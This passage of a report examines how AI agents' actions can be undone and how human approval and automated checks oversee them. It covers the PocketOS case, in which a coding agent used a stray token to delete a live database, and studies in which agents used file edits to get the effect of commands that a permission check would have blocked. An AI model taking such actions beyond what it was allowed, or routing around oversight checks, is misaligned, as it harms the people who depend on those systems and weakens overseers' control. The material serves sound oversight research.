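| Make a payment | No, but it can compensate | Pay the shortfall, or ask for the excess back | Delay, possible fees and dependence on the supplier |
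| Disclose confidential data | No, and it can't fully compensate | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient knows it |

The third row could lead to the last. If the agent attached one supplier's contract to a letter to a competitor, the competitor would learn the supplier's prices, and an apology would not undo that. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. That seems too strict for a mistaken complaint, which most suppliers would forgive, but it is right for the contract.

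The team can undo some steps only for a limited time. For example, it can cancel a payment that is waiting at the bank, but not one that has settled. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) points out that a reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it. If the company has already filed a tax return based on the wrong ledger, cancelling the 40 entries will not correct the return.

Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible. The labels are drafts prepared with AI assistance. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the others were more severe. An accountant should therefore ask why a supplier calls an action reversible before relying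 on the label.

### Preparing for mistakes

The team has several ways to make undoing easier, but it has to set them up before the agent starts.

The agent could work on a copy of the ledger. The accountant would then compare the copy with the original and transfer only the corrections she accepts. This works well for anything the team owns, but the agent can't copy a supplier's inbox or the bank's records. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services give agents private copies to work on and show any conflicts when the changes are merged. Most existing services were designed for people, who make fewer and more deliberate requests than agents do.

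A rehearsal runs through a step without carrying it out. Before step 6, for instance, the software could list every letter it would send, and a person reading the list might notice thirty-eight complaints about the same tax. But a rehearsal can't show how suppliers would react, and the facts may change before the real run. Someone also has to make sure that the rehearsal itself changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi note that even a database command that normally only reads data can call a function that changes it.

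Saving earlier versions of a file lets the team undo an agent's changes, but restoring one also erases any work other people have done on the file since. Suppose the agent makes mistakes while correcting the ledger on Monday, and a colleague enters 15 new invoices on Tuesday. Restoring Monday morning's version would remove both the mistakes and the invoices.

Waghmare and Sufi used four small text files to test two ways of undoing an agent's edit after the file had been edited again. Restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A three-way merge compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it and now, so that it can remove the agent's change and keep later ones. It succeeded on all four files when the later edit was in a different paragraph. When both edits affected the same line, it changed nothing and left the decision to a person.

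In a similar database test, removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check against the starting state would have passed.

Finally, the team can delay release. If letters wait in an outbox until Friday, a mistake found on Thursday can easily be corrected before they go out. *Atomix* (2026) applies this to agents by letting their tools run but holding back permanent effects until the software determines that they are safe to release. Its example is a travel booking that includes a refundable flight hold, a confirmation email and a hotel reservation with a cancellation fee. The software can cancel the hotel afterwards for a fee, but it has to hold back the email. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to check for mistakes.

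### Compensating transactions

Database researchers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. That is hard to guarantee for a job that lasts hours or days, because other users would have to wait for the records it was using. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of shorter ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect separately and is paired with another that compensates for it.

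*SagaLLM* (2025) uses this method to coordinate agents. The work consists of transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, with compensating transactions C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If Tⱼ fails, the software compensates for the completed ones in reverse order:

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

Suppose T₁ corrects the ledger, T₂ sends the letters of complaint and T₃ makes the payments. If the bank rejects the payments, C₂ withdraws the complaints and C₁ cancels the ledger entries. In the accountant's case, all three transactions succeeded and the mistake was discovered later, so the team also needs C₃ to settle the differences in the payments.

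Each compensation is a new action, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that it needs its own permissions and may fail. A supplier might refuse to return an overpayment, or the agent might apologise to the wrong 38 companies. The accountant would therefore want to review the apologies as carefully as she should have reviewed the complaints.

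Other people may also have acted on the original mistake. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases where the software compensates for an effect but an outside consequence of that effect remains. For example, a supplier that believed the complaint might have changed the tax in its own books, and the apology does not reverse that change.

### Finding everything that used the old rule

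Withdrawing the 2023 guidance is easier than finding every result that depended on it. Redirecting the agent at step 4 required a record of which source it had used for each invoice. After step 7, the team also needs to know which letter relied on which ledger entry, which payment followed from it, and who has used the ledger's totals since.

*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a database algorithm called Delete and Rederive, which first removes everything that might depend on the withdrawn item and then restores whatever still has other support. Suppose one of the 38 suppliers charged the right tax but also charged more than its contract allowed. The team would withdraw the whole complaint, then restore the part about the price because it is still valid.

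*MemTX* (2026) does something similar with an agent's stored information. When someone withdraws a record, the software follows recorded links to everything derived from it. It revokes conclusions and sets summaries aside to rebuild from the remaining sources. It compensates for reversible actions and marks the others as effects that have escaped. It can't follow a link that nobody recorded, so if a colleague typed the ledger's total into a cash forecast by hand, the forecast will stay wrong until someone remembers to correct it.

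These links have to be recorded when the agent acts, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later. Few researchers have dealt with this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for undoing outside effects such as payments were rarer still.

### How well agents recover

Agents that are good at a task may be much worse at recovering from problems partway through it, so an agent may not be the best choice to undo its own mistakes.

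*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with a common fault, in which a service carries out a request, such as a payment, but the connection drops before the agent receives confirmation. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and if it tries again, it may pay twice.

The researchers ran each task once normally and once with the fault. The agents completed 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs, or 83.5%. They then counted recoveries only among the tasks that the agent had completed normally:

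1,124 / 2,406 ≈ 46.7%

When the software simply repeated a request after an error, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate effect. A better method is to give each request a unique reference, so that the service can detect a repeat and skip it. For the three services in the main test that supported such references, recovery rose to 100%, with no duplicates. Across all 12 tasks, the improvement was about 11 percentage points and statistically uncertain, because most services did not use the reference.

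The main test used two small models (3 billion and 8 billion parameters), though Sah and colleagues report a similar gap with commercial models. The test measured how agents finish an interrupted action, not how they undo a completed one. The result still matters for undoing because confirmations of the accountant's 40 corrective payments could go missing in the same way.

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring undo itself. The researchers took successful runs by agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard, led the agents off course partway through, and tested whether they could return to the earlier state. A hidden setting might have changed even when the screen matched, so the researchers also replayed the rest of the original actions and checked that they still produced the original result.

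The agents rarely returned to an earlier state when left to continue as usual. When the researchers explicitly told them to restore that state and described it, the success rate rose more than tenfold, so it must have started below 10%. An accountant who wants an agent to undo something should probably tell it exactly which state to restore instead of asking it to "fix the problem".

In a separate experiment with one agent, Bang and colleagues restored the earlier state themselves. Going back partway led to more successes than starting from scratch, especially when the agent had only a few attempts. For the invoice job, that would mean returning to the end of step 3 and keeping the extracted figures.

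An agent returned to an earlier state also needs to know why it was returned. If the software restores the agent's memory along with the files, the agent may choose the 2023 guidance again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) deals with this by sending the agent back with a note about what went wrong.

### What current products restore

Several coding agents let users return to earlier saved states, which the agents' makers call "checkpoints". The agents do not pause at these checkpoints for a person to review the work. Claude Code saves a state before each message from the user, according to Anthropic's documentation, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both.

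| Change since the saved state | Does rewinding the files undo it? |
|---|---|
| Edits made with Claude's own file-editing tools | Yes, with the exceptions below |
| Changes made by shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) | No |
| Edits by other agents that Claude started | Usually not |
| Edits by the user or another session | Usually not, unless they affect the same files |
| Edits to linked files, which can be reached under more than one name | No; the software skips them and shows a warning |

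The second row is the easiest to overlook. If an agent deletes a file with a shell command, rewinding will not bring it back. WorkBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes the same limit in CodeBuddy Code, another coding agent. Anthropic recommends using its saved states for quick recovery within a session and separate version-control software for a permanent history.

If the invoice agent had corrected the ledger by running a script, rewinding could leave all 40 wrong entries in place. Rewinding also would not recall the letters or payments, since it restores only files and the conversation.

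### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the agent as Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent ran into a problem with its credentials while working in a test environment. In an unrelated file, it found a token, which works like a password for software. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the company had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions (quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database, and confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account.

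The agent deleted the database's storage volume with a single request. If it had used Railway's website, the customer would have had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but it used the interface for programs, where deletion was immediate. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a database deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer.

Accounts of the backups differ. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent also deleted the backups, which were on the same volume, and that the newest remaining restore point was months old. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

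Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full. Techzine reported that some data could not be fully recovered, but this may describe the situation before the recovery.

PocketOS got its database back, but the deletion was not reversible in Waghmare and Sufi's sense, because the company depended on Railway to restore the data. In the meantime, some rental companies could not find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* calls a backup that has never been restored "unverified", so a team that relies on backups should practise restoring them before it needs to.

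Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API. The delay can confuse users. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes seeing a volume still listed after deleting it, assuming the deletion had failed, and repeating it several times. An agent could make the same mistake with a letter waiting in an outbox and queue a second copy.

### What outsiders can find out about recovery

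The accountant might want to read how an agent handles a mistake like this before she uses it, but she may not find much. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mainly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. It recorded which controls each document described clearly.

| Control | Clearly described | Partly described |
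|---|---|---|
| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 | 40 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 |

Two documents clearly described recovery, and both were research papers. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, since it may leave the original damage in place. Many documents mentioned rollback without explaining which effects it could undo.

The audit assessed only what the public could see and did not check whether the controls worked. Products may have good recovery features that their makers haven't described, and even clearly described features may fail. One person did most of the coding, and the researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the counts don't represent all agents.

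Shi and DiFranzo recommend describing the consequences of undo as well as the command. "Restores the ledger" would become something like "restores the ledger, but does not recall letters, recover payments or correct reports that used the old figures". The accountant could ask a supplier for a similar description for each kind of action the supplier's agent can take.

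## When human approval gives no real control

Letters and payments are hard to take back, so the accounts team might require the agent to ask for approval before every action. The accountant has other work, so a clerk answers the prompts. If reading needs approval as well as writing, the invoice job produces at least 680 prompts: two to find and open the tax guidance, 200 to open invoices, 200 to open contracts, 40 to correct the ledger, 38 to send letters and 200 to release payments. At 20 seconds each, they would take the clerk nearly four hours.

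If the agent has opened the old guidance, 118 of those prompts are for a wrong entry, letter or payment. He can refuse any of them, but if he approves them all, the log will show that a person authorised every action, which looks like close control.

### What the clerk would need

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for oversight that reduces risk. The person overseeing the system needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or the effects of what it does. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and respond to it. She also needs self-control, which includes being able to keep her attention on the job, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly.

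Competence is not on this list because Sterz and colleagues think it makes the listed conditions easier to meet. They also think time pressure undermines those conditions. An office can easily forget both competence and time pressure, so it makes sense to check them separately.

| What the person needs | Does the clerk have it? |
|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Yes, if a refusal really blocks the action |
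| Information | No; the prompt names a file or a payment but doesn't mention the newer guidance |
| Competence | Perhaps not; he may not know that the tax rule changed |
| Time | About 20 seconds per prompt |
| Attention | Probably less with every hour |
| A reason to use his power | A weak one; the team wants the invoices paid by Friday, and each refusal causes a delay |

An approval prompt gives the clerk only the power to refuse, and he lacks most of the other things he needs for real control. More prompts would give him more chances to refuse but would not teach him about tax.

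Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and the same clerk could be effective against a different mistake. If the agent tried to pay a company he had never heard of, the prompt would show him the name, and 20 seconds might be enough to catch the mistake.

Making the clerk more accountable might not help. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must justify their conduct will often pay closer attention, but they also describe how accountability can backfire. If the clerk has to file a report whenever he refuses an action but can approve one with a single click, he may approve actions he has doubts about.

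On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. The clerk would bear little moral responsibility for the wrong tax, because he could not have known about it from what he saw. They warn that this is not a legal definition, and whoever signs the accounts may still be liable. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call the result an illusion of human control, in which people are given responsibility for preventing harm but not the means. People may sense when they lack real control. In a drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash.

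### Approving commands in Claude Code

The best data on approval prompts comes from software development. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

The 97% approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are for safe, routine commands and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that the same users are willing to say no when the question seems worth considering. It doesn't mean that two in five plans were dangerous, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

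Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

An experiment provides stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and Anthropic's automated check, which it calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

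| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the automated check therefore gained about half a percentage point.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although the check itself did not get worse. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Fatigue or habit is still the obvious explanation. The clerk would reach 50 prompts while the agent was still opening invoices.

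Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command would not have damaged their own work, and they might have been more careful on their own projects. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the check in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

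Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because the users in the two groups may have been doing different work and an AI model graded the harm.

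The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the main conclusion, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not make them safe. He also pointed out in his blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which has the same title as Anthropic's article, that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on.

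### Replacing the clerk with software

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an earlier version of the check decided what to allow:

1. Reading and searching files went ahead unchecked, because neither changes anything.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also went ahead, because users could review them later in the version history.
3. For almost everything else, a model made a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
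4. If it said no, the model considered the action again, this time reasoning through the case before it decided.

The model received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the results of the agent's searches or the contents of the files it read. It also did not receive the agent's explanations, so these could not persuade it to approve an action. After a block, the agent looked for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stopped the agent and turned to a person.

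This version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

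There is a strong case for replacing the clerk with such a check. People miss most dangerous commands and seem to miss more as the session goes on, while the software catches most of them and does not tire. Keeping the clerk as well adds almost nothing. The clerk could instead use the four hours spent on prompts to read the plan or the corrected ledger, where people seem more willing to object.

An independent test was much less favourable to the software. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for work on computer systems. The user's aim was clear in each request, but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions that it should have stopped.

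This was partly because 93 of the actions were edits to project files, which the check did not cover. Agents often used such edits to get the same effect as a command that the check would have covered. Even among the other 160 actions, the check missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases and most real work is less ambiguous. They published in April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check. In a pilot with Apollo Research, a safety company that attacked the check with synthetic cases, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The current version might also do better on the ambiguous requests, but the pilot can't show this because its attacks were of a different kind.

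These tests all concern dangerous commands, but a professional may worry more about mistaken judgements. A command that deletes a database usually looks dangerous to anyone who can read it and knows what the user asked for, whereas the invoice agent's mistake does not. Under the rules above, the agent could open the 2023 guidance unchecked because that only reads a file. It could also correct the ledger unchecked if the ledger were a file in the project folder. The letters and payments would be checked, but they would match the user's request to put errors right and pay invoices. Because the check would not cover the guidance, all 118 wrong actions could pass.

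This objection is right about the check, but it also applies to the clerk, who would see the same letters and payments and would not see the guidance either. It supports having someone who knows tax law review the choice of guidance, which is a very different job from approving 680 actions one at a time.

Dangerous commands and mistaken judgements are also harder to separate than the objection implies. In the ambiguous cases, whether a command was dangerous depended on what the user had meant. Software can also catch some professional mistakes if it has the right evidence. The rule about ten suppliers with the same error would catch this one, and Canale and Soulis's AI supervisors noticed most failing runs. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests automated approval that takes account of a command's consequences and rolls the command back if the approver blocks it. An approver that saw 40 ledger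 entries change in the same way would have more evidence than one that saw a single payment.

Someone still has to decide which guidance the software should treat as correct. If two competent accountants could defend different treatments of the same invoice, the software may have no settled answer to check against.

### Attention, awareness and skill

Suppose the accountant takes over from the clerk. She knows that the tax rule changed, so she starts with the competence he lacked. Three things could still make her reviews worse. Automation bias can affect a single decision, loss of awareness can build up over an afternoon, and loss of skill takes months or years.

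Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study of flying by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. Even very experienced radiologists did worse after wrong suggestions, so expertise does not remove the problem.

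Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system nearly always works, it is rational to spend attention elsewhere, so laziness does not explain all of this. An accountant who has checked 300 entries and found nothing wrong has repeatedly seen how little checking achieves. This experience can lead to a habit that psychologists call "learned carelessness".

The problem of awareness predates desktop computers in offices. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. An operator who runs a plant by hand has a mental picture of its current state, made up of his own predictions and decisions. Building that picture takes time, and some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do it. The accountant has no such picture if a prompt about invoice 143 interrupts her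 other work.

Watching an agent continuously is not a good alternative to approving its steps. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, quotes her point that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Approval prompts at least require a response, but responding can become a habit.

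The same problem seems to occur with AI agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who supervise coding agents. The developers became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review, treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An accountant could similarly assume that a ledger is correct because it balances.

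Loss of skill is the most worrying possibility for a profession. Bainbridge expected operators to develop knowledge through use and feedback, and automation takes away both. An accountant who has not chosen a tax rule herself for two years may be slower to notice an outdated one, and a trainee who has only ever approved an agent's choices may never learn to make them.

The evidence that using AI erodes people's abilities is thinner. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi summarise research that links sustained use of AI to weaker skills and less critical thinking. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain areas. They call that evidence initial, and it does not show that anyone lost an ability. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers does not show this either, because people can recover from tiredness overnight.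 A convincing study would have to test the same professionals without AI before and after months of using it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi raise a further possible risk. Developers often train models on people's reactions, so if tired reviewers approve anything that reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then find it even harder to spot problems. This effect would be hard to detect because the approval rate would stay high.

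### Whether adding a person improves the result

Even a reviewer who misses a lot might improve the result on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g. Leaving out a correction for small samples, it is

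g = (average with both − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Giving the whole task to the stronger of the two would therefore have worked better.

Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues show how this can happen. The AI was equally accurate on both.

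| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who were bad at spotting fake reviews had no good way to tell which of the AI's answers were wrong. Across all the experiments, people working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

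These experiments are only indirect evidence about approving an agent's actions, because in nearly all of them a person received a suggestion and made one final decision, such as how to classify an image. The experiments also measured average performance, and a reviewer who slightly lowers the average may still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster. But the results count against the common assumption that a final human decision must be an improvement.

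In an update on generative AI, which produces text or images, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers up to 26 October 2026 and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could be used for the second figure. AI agents did the searching, selection and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Results tended to be better when people and AI divided the task, but this analysis was exploratory and cannot show that the division caused the improvement.

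Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this picture is too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. Of the 74 papers behind the original review, only ten included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. When people received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48. No study directly compared groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

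If feedback does matter, the clerk is at a disadvantage, because he would find out about the wrong tax only if a supplier complained and somebody told him.

### Proposals for keeping reviewers effective

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want the people who build and deploy agents to treat the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. They sort their proposals into six groups. Applied to the accounts team, these might look like this:

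| Group | Example from the invoice job |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The accountant records which tax rule applies before she sees the agent's choice |
| Decision design | The agent finishes all the ledger corrections, then shows them together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The team watches whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same |
| Training and exercises | The accountant regularly does a batch of invoices without AI |
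| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer is not someone who gains when the payments go out early |

The second row would probably help most in catching the old tax rule, since 40 changes to the same tax are hard to miss on a single page.

They recommend combining several of these measures. They support individual measures with earlier research, but some of their ideas are new, and they do not test the whole set. Breaks, rotation and separate roles still work when the reviewer's judgement has already weakened, whereas a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" needs a reviewer who is still thinking. However, doing invoices by hand takes time that the agent was supposed to save, and people may dislike software that makes them stop and think.

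They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is still under way. Claude Code's users have adapted, but many did so by turning the approval prompts off.

Better explanations and logs are part of the solution, but they may not be enough. A tired reviewer may not read a better log, and in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a better interface helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more.

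### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

A team can test whether its reviews work by planting errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call these planted errors "canaries". Anthropic's experiment used the same idea, but it planted only one command per person, so it could measure only the group's performance. To assess an individual reviewer, a team needs to plant many more errors in the work that person reviews.

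Suppose the team plants 20 errors over two months and the accountant catches 14. Her estimated catch rate is 70%, but with so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The figure also gives a rough idea of what she misses in the agent's real work. If she found seven real errors over the same period, the estimated total is

7 / 0.7 = 10

so about three probably got through. This holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

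A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the team also has to count how often she rejects sound work. Psychologists combine the two in a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of errors she rejects, F is the share of sound items she rejects, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. If she rejects 70% of errors, d′ is about 2.2 when she also rejects 5% of sound items, and about 0.5 when she rejects half of them. A d′ of zero means she cannot tell errors from sound items.

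The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the team is worried about. Misread totals are easy to plant and fairly easy to spot, so a test using only those would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. A fair test for the invoice job would include outdated guidance, a contract for the wrong warehouse and a missing document, with a separate catch rate for each. An accountant might catch 95% of the misread totals but only 20% of the outdated guidance, and an average would hide the difference. Planting some errors early in a session and some late would show whether she tires, as Anthropic's testers seemed to.

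The team must also make sure a planted error cannot do harm. In Anthropic's experiment, the software changed only the text on the screen. In the invoice job, the software should keep planted entries out of the live ledger and remove them from the review afterwards, whether or not she noticed them.

Measuring people in this way is a form of surveillance, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge, and an employer could later use the results to judge someone's performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If the accountant's bonus depended on finding planted errors, she might learn to spot errors that look planted and pay less attention to the rest.

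They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. The team could also tell her soon afterwards what she missed, feedback that most of the experiments left out. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that practice with a system's errors can help people recognise them later. If every reviewer misses the outdated guidance, the team should probably change what it shows them before blaming any of them.

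## Deciding which steps a person should check

If the accountant catches most of the planted misread totals but few of the planted outdated rules, she could spend less time on the totals and look up the tax rule herself. Each of the seven steps in the invoice job can have its own form of control, so the team doesn't have to choose between 680 approval prompts and a single signature at the end.

### Ways of sharing control

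*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels of automation for sharing control of a remote underwater vehicle between an operator and a computer. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer acts only if the person approves, and one level higher, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At the highest level, the computer acts by itself and decides whether to tell anyone.

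The scale helps a designer decide what should happen if the person does nothing. For example, the agent should wait for the accountant's approval before sending a letter to a supplier, but it can keep opening contracts without approval.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work itself into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. This helps with steps that look like a single task, such as finding the tax rules:

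| Function | In step 1 of the invoice job | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Search for tax guidance | Agent |
| Analysing it | List the versions and how they differ | Agent |
| Deciding | Choose the version that applies | Accountant |
| Acting | Load that version for the later steps | Agent |

The accountant makes only the decision herself, the step where the job went wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues also caution that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Here, she can choose the right version only if the agent's search has found it.

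*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy by the role left to its user. This scheme helps a designer decide which controls to build.

| User's role | How the work proceeds | Controls the user has |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Full control; the agent acts only on request or with approval |
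| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out steps | Editing the agent's work and taking it over |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Pausing, commenting and requesting changes |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it is blocked or needs a signature | Choosing which actions need approval, and answering requests |
| Observer | The agent works alone | A log and an emergency off switch |

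If an accountant acts as a consultant, the agent might ask her, "Which tax guidance applies to these invoices?" She then has to think about the rule before she sees the agent's choice. If she acts as an approver, the agent might instead say, "I will use the 2023 guidance. Continue?" It might also not ask her at all, because it could open the old file without being blocked.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability, so a very capable agent can still consult its user. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent with only a calculator could run all day unsupervised and do little harm. The accounts team could similarly reduce the risk by removing the agent's access to the bank, without adding checks.

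They describe one level for the whole agent, but a job with seven steps may need several. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) lets the same agent have a different level for each task. It also separates the authority to carry out a task from the authority to divide it up, start it, or change how people and agents work together. The invoice agent could have the authority to make payments but not to decide when a payment run begins.

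These schemes are more useful for describing the options than for choosing between them. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), Sheridan himself said the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a critic that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A designer who labels step 6 "user as approver" still doesn't know whether the approval is worth the accountant's time.

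### What a check is worth

A simple rule for that is to check a step when

e × d × L > c

Here e is the chance that the step is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the check. With an invented error rate of 2%, a catch rate of one half and a loss of 10,000, the left side is

0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100

so the check is worth up to 100. If a hurried reviewer catches only 5% of errors, the same check is worth 10.

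A check often prevents less than the total damage a mistake could cause. If a review before step 6 would catch the mistake anyway, an earlier check saves only the extra rework. That saving should be weighed against the burden of the check, including the delay and the time spent on false alarms.

The rule gives very different answers for different parts of the invoice job. All the numbers here are invented:

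| Check | Error rate | Catch rate | Loss avoided | Worth of check | Cost |
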